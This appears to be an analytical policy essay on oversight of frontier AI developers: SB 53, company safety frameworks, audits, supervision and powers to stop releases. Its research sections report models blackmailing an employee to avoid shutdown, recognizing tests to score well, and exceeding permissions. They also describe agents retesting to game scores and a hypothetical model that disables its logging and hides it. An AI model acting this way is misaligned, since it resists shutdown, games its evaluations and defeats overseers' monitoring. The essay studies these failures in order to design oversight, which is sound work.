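METR based this on a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own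 researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. But readers could not check how the evidence supported those conclusions, so they had to rely on METR's judgment.

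Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Despite the timing, METR may not have prompted Anthropic's declaration, because their judgments differed. METR thought models from July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, while Anthropic based its declaration on future models. Anthropic's staff may have reached their view independently, or METR's questions may have helped them reach it. A dated record of the company's internal assessments would help settle this.

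The declaration also has fewer automatic consequences than it would have had earlier, because Version 3.0 had already removed the commitment to pause training if a threshold was met and Anthropic's safeguards fell short. The finding reached a document for investors, which is good evidence of upward reporting, but the announcement does not yet show that the finding changed training, a release or the amount of compute for safety.

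If Karnofsky's argument is right, we should expect this combination of greater candor and weaker consequences. After Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, it raised one of its risk ratings, disclosed embarrassing lapses and declared that it had met a threshold. More capable models could also explain the higher rating and the declaration, so this does not prove that the policy change made the company more candid. A regulator still has to decide how strong the automatic consequences of a finding can be before they discourage people from making it.

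### Disputed promises at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other disputes concern whether companies did what their frameworks required. Gallagher describes three, with the companies' answers.

| Company | Promise | What it did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misalignment when a model's cyberattack ability is high | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, while acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods |
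| Google | Evaluate updates with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026 | The older model's evaluations applied, and additional ones confirmed that the update was safe |
| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9 percent, a week after publishing the rule | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |

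Of the three cases, OpenAI's is the closest to an alleged breach of SB 53, which had taken effect the month before and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI's answer depends on how one reads its framework. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so on its reading, the duty to add safeguards depended on a capability it could not reliably measure.

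A disagreement over wording does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, and a court might accept the company's interpretation. But no independent party had to settle the disagreement before the release. If the Attorney General had objected later, users would already have had the model.

Google may have fallen short more on documentation than on safety work. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A week after launching it, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, a document describing the model and its evaluations. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on that new model. If Google carried out the additional evaluations before launching Deep Think, it had done more safety work than it had published, but outsiders could not verify this at the time.

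xAI's promise was the easiest to check because it set a number. Its first full framework had appeared in August 2025, six months after the company's own deadline and before SB 53 took effect. The exception for coding models is hard to square with the risk that the rule addressed, since an agent that writes and runs code can do more than one that only answers questions. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI may have made that model more honest, or it may have trained it only until it passed.

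In each of these cases the company had a commercial reason to ship. Gallagher argues for stronger regulation and selects cases that support it, so the essay cannot show how often companies keep their promises. It does show that a published framework can let the company decide, at release, what its promise meant.

### The first year of SB 53

The clearest change around the time the law took effect was in developers' documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a useful starting point because it compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before the new duties began.

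| Element | Frameworks that included it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to limit dangerous uses of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

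The frameworks were already similar in several ways, as theories of outside pressure predict. The elements that could be most burdensome, such as stopping development or testing a model's full abilities, were less common than promises of oversight or future updates. But companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, so most of their content cannot be attributed to SB 53. Including an element in a framework also does not show that staff carried it out.

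Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk tiers that trigger no binding measures. The more detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic loosened weeks later.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar distinction on May 28, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI wrote that its voluntary Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks. According to the document, the voluntary framework can use different definitions of catastrophic risk, does not depend on legal compute thresholds and may go beyond what the law requires.

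A company can have sensible reasons to keep two documents. Staff may want to try a new test without making every experimental promise a legal duty, and the legal definitions may not match the risks that researchers consider most important. But having two documents also lets a company keep its strongest promises out of the one the state enforces. An Illinois auditor who checked only a thin legal framework could find full compliance while the company weakened the policy that guided its work.

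OpenAI's legal framework may still affect safety work even though it is separate from the voluntary one. OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices, and the legal one applies parts of the voluntary approach. The useful test would be whether evaluators can identify a release that the legal framework stopped or a fix that it required. The slowdown of Astra is the closest case in 2026, but OpenAI attributed it to the voluntary framework.

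Ten months after SB 53's duties began, people were still working out how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies can verify their claims. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

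So few people are available for this work that they move between the companies and the state. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can give a regulator knowledge it would otherwise lack. They also make officials and companies more likely to share assumptions about what counts as adequate testing.

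SB 53's first year gives outsiders a better record of published frameworks than of enforcement or incident reporting. When a company reports an incident, the public does not automatically learn what the company changed. From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. As with workplace injuries, a low number of reported incidents could reflect underreporting, for example if companies decided that an incident did not meet the legal definition. To learn whether the law had changed safety work, officials would need to follow up on individual reports with the company and find out what happened to the model.

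## Experiments on whether required tests measure alignment

If a test caught a model disabling its logging, officials might later learn that the developer had retrained the model and that it now passed. They would still not know whether the retraining had stopped the behavior or only improved the test score. A company can run every required test honestly and act on every failure, yet still have a model that is no better aligned outside the tests, which would be a case of means-ends decoupling. Researchers can study this possibility by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing the results, an experiment that is rarely possible with factories or accounting departments.

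### Two ways to pass the same test

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how AI models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed the employee. Anthropic set out to train its models not to do this.

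In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, and none of it showed a model using software tools to act by itself. They then compared ways of closing the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so that text could not have described the test.

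The main measure was a model's average rate of misbehavior across three dilemmas that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. This reduced misbehavior surprisingly little until they added reasoning about ethics to the responses.

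They also tried data much less like the test. In this data, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives each dataset's size in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
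|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

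The last two models in the table did equally well on the test, but they differed in a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran to look for a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The researchers consider training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

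Anthropic similarly trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Teaching principles through documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Few of these documents related to blackmail, but training on a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

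Other developers may not get the same benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two scored about the same on more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. The documents, the model and the later training all differed from Anthropic's, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a law requiring a particular training method could fail much as a fixed test could.

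Anthropic had not solved the problem either. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### If a law names the test

Suppose a state had required these three dilemmas in 2025 and allowed a model to misbehave in at most 5 percent of trials. One company trains its model on similar dilemmas, and another trains its model to give good advice. Both models misbehave in about 1 percent of trials and both companies file truthful reports, but only the second company's model behaves better in other situations. The first company's engineers may not know this, because they did what the law required and saw the score improve.

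In this case, the better method also needed only about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of lookalike dilemmas, so a company that knew about both methods would have no reason to prefer the worse one. But Kutasov and colleagues could tell which was better only because they had kept a second assessment separate from the training. A company that runs only the required test would not have that evidence.

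Banning developers from training models on cases similar to those in a required test would go too far. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible for narrow faults, such as one known trick for getting a model to ignore its rules. It becomes a problem when officials treat a few test cases as a sample of something much broader. Small details can also affect the result. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so if a law fixed the test's wording, the test might partly measure the effect of a name.

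A fixed pass mark creates a statistical problem as well. Imagine a test of 200 tasks that a model passes if it disables its logging on no more than ten. A model that does so on 7 percent of such tasks would fail 14 on average, but luck would let it pass about 17 percent of the time. If the developer tested five versions of the model, none of them any better than the others, the chance that at least one passed would be

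1 − 0.83^5 ≈ 0.6.

The developer could then release that version and accurately report its score. To interpret that score, an inspector would need to know how many times the developer had run the test and on which versions.

### Models that recognize tests

Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate may also reflect an ability to recognize tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that the model often recognized when researchers were testing it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda attributed the model's perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests to this ability. This explanation is compatible with the one about training, since practice on artificial dilemmas could also make them easier to recognize. Under either explanation, the score is a poor guide to how the model acts when it believes the consequences are real.

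A model's score can improve just because the model gets better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model never disables its logging when it recognizes a test, but does so on 5 percent of other tasks. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 5 percent, or 1 percent. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.25 percent. A regulator would see a fourfold improvement even though the model disables its logging as often as before when customers use it.

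Recent models seem to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed about as well as the old one on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argued that such tests will become more misleading over time, and that similar scores therefore suggest OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, because a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. But a regulator could no longer assume that models with equal scores behave equally well.

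Researchers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, and this method may also become less reliable. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey's team wants to inspect the activity inside models directly. A law that specified today's method could soon be out of date.

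### How far experts agree

Instead of requiring a fixed test, regulators could ask specialists to judge the quality of a developer's safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how consistently specialists make this kind of judgment. They built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by AI models, with each pair labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final set includes only judgments they felt strongly about.

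Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the discussion and filtering, agreement with other researchers was only 53 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, so a regulator short of experts could not simply use a model instead.

Experts who match the labels 77 percent of the time share some idea of good research, but a company's result could still depend heavily on whom it hired. Two auditors who each matched the labels at that rate and made their errors independently would agree with each other on about 65 percent of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²). Agreement would probably be lower on the doubtful cases that the filtering removed, where a regulator would most want advice.

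TASTE also does not establish which proposals would have led to useful results, so agreement does not show that the judgments were right. But an auditor examining a finished test has more evidence than a researcher reading a proposal, and can check whether the evaluators used the final model and whether the tasks resembled its training data. The TASTE result is mainly a reason for caution about laws that would have an auditor certify a company's whole research program as adequate.

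### Targets that improved behavior

A required target could lead to real improvements on failures that are easier to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten such failures, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and obeying harmful requests. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model and used the scores to choose its next attempt. The agents worked for up to 48 hours on each failure.

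The choice of target was important. For each failure the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, from different sources. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent had therefore closed half its gap to 100 percent. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes a root, so an agent could not make up for failing one test by doing very well on another. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40 percent, but the geometric mean is zero.

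The agents never saw the test questions, and a second benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. Selected methods also reduced the behavior in almost all the conversational audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

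A law that required progress on several different tests, with at least one kept secret, should therefore produce more real work than a law with a single published test. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings on blackmail. The audits in Chen and colleagues' main experiments checked for the same failure in new settings, whereas Anthropic's audit checked for many kinds of misbehavior, including kinds the training had not addressed. Training a model against several forms of deception can make it more honest in other situations without making it less likely to seek power.

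Improving one behavior can also make a model worse at others. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but their samples were too small to detect moderate losses. A developer under pressure to meet a safety target might not look for such losses, especially if the law did not require it to.

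Automated research might still relieve the shortage of alignment specialists, because the agents cost about $4 an hour and the study's human researchers cost $150. The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. However, the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts and probably included some luck.

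Some agents tried to exploit that luck by testing the same model again in the hope of a higher score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those cases involved this kind of retesting. A developer close to a legal threshold would also be tempted to retest its model.

In one trial that more closely resembled a frontier developer's work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures at once. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise scores on this same type of audit, so the result doesn't show how the trained model would do on an independent one.

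None of this helps with a failure that nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may be new or very rare, and that others may appear only during work lasting several days. For example, a model might disable its logging only on day-long tasks. Agents could run hundreds of half-hour experiments on flattery, but each check for this behavior might take a day or more.

### Alignment has no equivalent of a restatement

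In accounting, a restatement can expose a false report on controls years later, because the invoices and bank records still exist and the company's report doesn't change when a sale took place.

An alignment report contains claims about what a model would do in situations that mostly haven't happened. If a year passes without trouble, the report may have been right, the dangerous situation may not have arisen, or the model may have misbehaved without anyone noticing. Developers replace their models every few months, often before anyone can find out which. After an accident, a company that rated the risk "low" can say it never claimed the risk was zero.

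OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the document, the company added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which tests its staff had built after training the model, which readers need to know to judge whether a good score reflects practice on the test. These changes explained the limits of OpenAI's evidence, and no outside fact had forced the company to admit an error.

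Incidents can provide such facts. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unwanted behavior, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and notified the agencies. An official could compare reports like this with the company's earlier statements about the same model. But incidents reveal only failures that someone noticed, and a company with poor monitoring will notice fewer.

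Retesting an old model with a newer method comes closer to a restatement. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, did so 48 percent of the time when tested without its production safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The older model's result is more informative because it exposed a frequent failure in a product that OpenAI had already judged fit to release. The newer model's result deserves less confidence because OpenAI had an obvious reason to correct that failure before releasing it.

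Researchers can also retest other companies' models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code or assisting fraud.

If regulators collected enough retests, they could calculate something like the disclosure rate that Rice and Weber calculated from restatements. Suppose they retested 40 models a year after release and found serious failures in ten. If developers had originally reported the failures in three of those ten, the disclosure rate would be 30 percent. This rate would leave out failures that the newer method also missed, just as the accounting figure leaves out errors that nobody discovered. Retesting requires the model itself, so developers would have to keep old models and give testers access to them.

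Outside auditors can choose tests the developer has not prepared for, and they sometimes see evidence withheld from the public, as METR did at Anthropic. But their methods are no better than the developers'. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's auditing methods cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action. In Chen and colleagues' main audits, one Claude model both invented the scenarios and judged the answers, so any blind spot it had could affect both steps. A secret test also becomes less useful once an auditor describes a failure in enough detail for the developer to fix it, because the developer can then train on similar cases. The auditor then needs a new test for the next model.

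## Oversight designs meant to tie programs to the work

Even a good test changes nothing unless its result reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to make that happen, from auditors who answer to a company's board to officials who can stop a training run. The proposals differ mainly in who sees a bad result, how soon, and what that person can do. Other industries have tried versions of most of them.

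### Security rules in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares US security rules for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services, defense contractors and classified information. The researchers, who work at the policy institute RAND, chose these cases for variety. Government agencies run some of the programs and industry bodies run others. Some are voluntary, and together they protect both buildings and data. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI developer at the time.

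They concluded that such a program needs a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for organizations that fail the check. Where any of these was weak, organizations complied less and left more gaps in their security.

The Pentagon at first let defense contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put required controls, such as multifactor authentication, in place. This was a case of policy-practice decoupling. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to undergo an independent assessment as part of winning a contract.

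The other kind of decoupling occurred in payment card companies' security program, which uses automated scanners to look for weaknesses in networks. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so some organizations received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

The federal office that enforces health privacy rules had legal powers but too few staff. The rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point the office had 60 investigators, or fewer than one per 16,000 organizations. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of companies, so it would be more likely to lack expertise than staff time.

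Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach protects best, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated organizations were. Another limitation is that they studied protection against theft and attack. An inspector can often see whether a security control is switched on, but nobody can inspect a model's alignment that directly.

### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board of directors, which makes it harder for managers to bury their findings. They would contribute to an AI risk program mainly by improving upward reporting. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions.

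For the model that disables its logging, an audit of the model would check whether the test reflects how it behaves in real use. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company's monitoring would detect that a log had stopped recording. An audit of governance would establish whether the release committee saw the result and who could overrule the committee.

Audits of models need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance cost less and stay valid longer, because companies rarely change who may approve a release. A company might therefore be tempted to audit only its governance. Its board could then receive a clean report on the release committee every year, even though nobody has checked whether the committee's tests can detect deception. Governance audits still have some value, since company-wide weaknesses were the ones that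 predicted fraud in the Sarbanes-Oxley data.

The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether employees or outsiders should do the assessment. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a senior internal auditor brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see.

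Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks, but that is weak evidence that it prevents disasters, and Gomez and colleagues compare their options by argument rather than by measuring results. An annual audit would also review most models only after their release, since they put the gap between major releases at about 110 days, or roughly three releases a year. And an internal auditor has only as much influence as the board. If the founder dominates the board, its members may hear about the deception and do nothing.

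### Outside audits and who pays for them

Outside auditors have more distance from management. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that they could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It adds that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what the tests are meant to measure.

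Supporters of mandatory audits before deployment want release to depend on the audit. Someone other than the developer would set a safety standard, an independent auditor would examine each new model against it, and the developer could not release a model that failed. Illinois's yearly audit includes neither the outside standard nor the power to stop a release.

An audit before deployment would also put pressure on the auditor to finish by the launch date. If the auditor needs three more weeks to run day-long tasks, the client loses three weeks of sales, and a client that chooses its own auditor can choose a faster one next time. Fees put similar pressure on the South African safety auditors. Illinois's ban on result-based fees would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor.

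A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them through a levy on developers, much as financial regulators charge the firms they oversee. It could also test auditors by planting a known fault in a model and seeing which of them find it. Researchers exposed the weak payment card scanners similarly, by checking whether they detected known flaws.

An independent auditor's job may still be too narrow. California's two new audit laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under that definition, an auditor could complete an audit without judging whether the model is safe. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on the state's register to conduct such audits.

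Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 offers an incentive instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the law as relevant to the company's liability, but not conclusive. Courts could come to accept these audits as proof of care, as they did with the grievance procedures that Edelman studied. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a California-specific system while national and international standards were still developing.

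*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has set a much earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. With less than a month to choose, many developers will probably turn to evaluators they already know.

### Supervision modeled on bank examiners

Examiners follow large US banks all year. They can demand internal documents, attend meetings and question staff, and they read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants.

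Supervisors can see how a company reached a decision, which annual reports usually leave out. A developer might report that senior staff reviewed a test result before approving a release. A supervisor could compare drafts of the assessment, notice that a paragraph about deception was missing from the third, and ask executives why they still approved the release. Supervisors could also follow models that a company runs only internally, as it may do with its most capable models for months before any release.

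Between three and six US companies develop frontier AI. Giving each a supervisory team as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people, whereas New York's AI office got its first full-time employee only in September. Developers could easily afford a levy to pay the supervisors, but many would have to come from the same small pool of specialists as alignment teams.

Close contact also risks capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. A supervisor may hope for a job at the company or, after years among its staff, come to share their view of risks. Much of the work is confidential, so outsiders might not notice capture. Remedies from banking and nuclear power include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait before they join a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Five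 years would be too long in AI, since one developer could release about 16 models in that time. But with faster rotation, supervisors would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful.

Well-informed supervisors can still fail to act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

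The Assure Act, a bill California lawmakers proposed in early December, borrows part of this design. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors based inside a company would learn more than auditors who visit once a year, but they would be as open to capture as bank examiners. If the developer also chose and paid them, they would have a commercial reason to be lenient.

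### Employees who report outside the company

Until California has such auditors, its law relies heavily on insiders. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without routine checks, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling, for example, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

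Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's wording excludes outside contract testers, as well as software engineers who come across a hidden test result but do not work on risk. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal acts, but releasing a deceptive model might not be illegal.

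An evaluator who qualifies may still hesitate, because good evidence that a model hides its actions may not connect the model to harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic.

A complaint channel can also become ceremonial without anyone intending it. If nobody uses the channel, directors will receive a report of zero complaints every quarter. They might conclude that staff have no concerns, when the real reason is that staff don't trust the channel. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the company could help show which explanation is right.

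### Power to stop training or a release

Auditors, supervisors and whistleblowers can report a problem, but they can't hold back a model unless the law or the company gives them that power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

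David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that an established company would use regulation to protect its position. Anthropic could benefit because it already employs evaluators whom a smaller rival would have to find, and officials might base their standards on tests that Anthropic already runs. But the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic, and would give its rivals time to catch up. Sacks's objection is therefore more persuasive about who writes the standards than about whether the government should be able to stop a training run. Limiting the rules to the largest developers and having independent researchers help write the tests would partly address it.

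Hashim and colleagues write that three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before any release of an advanced model.
- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
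- **SAFE AI Act.** This bipartisan draft would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every 110 days would release about five more in that time.

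California's Assure Act would let state officials halt AI training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

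An approval requirement can fail if the regulator is too slow. The program that authorizes cloud services for US government use struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not authorized. If an AI law covered only public releases, a developer waiting for approval could keep using its model internally, where few outsiders would see what it did. A regulator could also clear its backlog by approving almost everything.

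Stronger powers can also discourage developers from looking for problems, so a regulator that can block a model should see the original test records as well as the developer's conclusions, and be able to run its own tests.

### How detailed the rules should be

Officials who can stop a release need a standard for deciding when to do it. In their report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

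The industries that Mitch and colleagues studied had the same difficulty. One security manager found the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees found detailed rules too rigid. A rule that requires a fence, for example, might suit a chemical plant but not an open university campus with dangerous chemicals in one building, where it makes more sense to control access to that building. One expert also warned that organizations may complete the required steps and assume they are secure.

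Flexible rules require more judgment from both regulated organizations and regulators. Because they lacked the expertise, small health care providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that privacy rules required. Regulators must also review each plan individually, and two reviewers may disagree about what is good enough. Frontier developers have the expertise to write a plan, so for AI the reviewer is more likely to be the weak point.

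As a compromise, an AI law could follow the payment card rules, which prescribe specific measures but accept an alternative if a company can show that it achieves the same objective. The law could require developers to test the version they will release, include test tasks as long as the ones customers will give it, and record who approved the release and why. Evaluators would choose the tasks and could change them for each new model. A developer that wanted to skip a fixed step would have to prove that its substitute worked as well.

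### Two weeks before a launch

Suppose again that, two weeks before a launch, a test catches a model disabling its logging and concealing that it did so. The evaluators want a delay, but the sales team has already told customers the launch date. The form of oversight partly determines what happens next.

| Oversight | Who would learn of the result before launch | Who could delay the release |
|---|---|---|
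| Self-reporting | Managers and executives, if the evaluators' report reaches them | Executives |
| Annual outside audit | The same people, unless an audit happens to be under way | Executives |
| Continuous supervision | The same people and the supervisors, probably within days | Executives, and the regulator if the law allows it |

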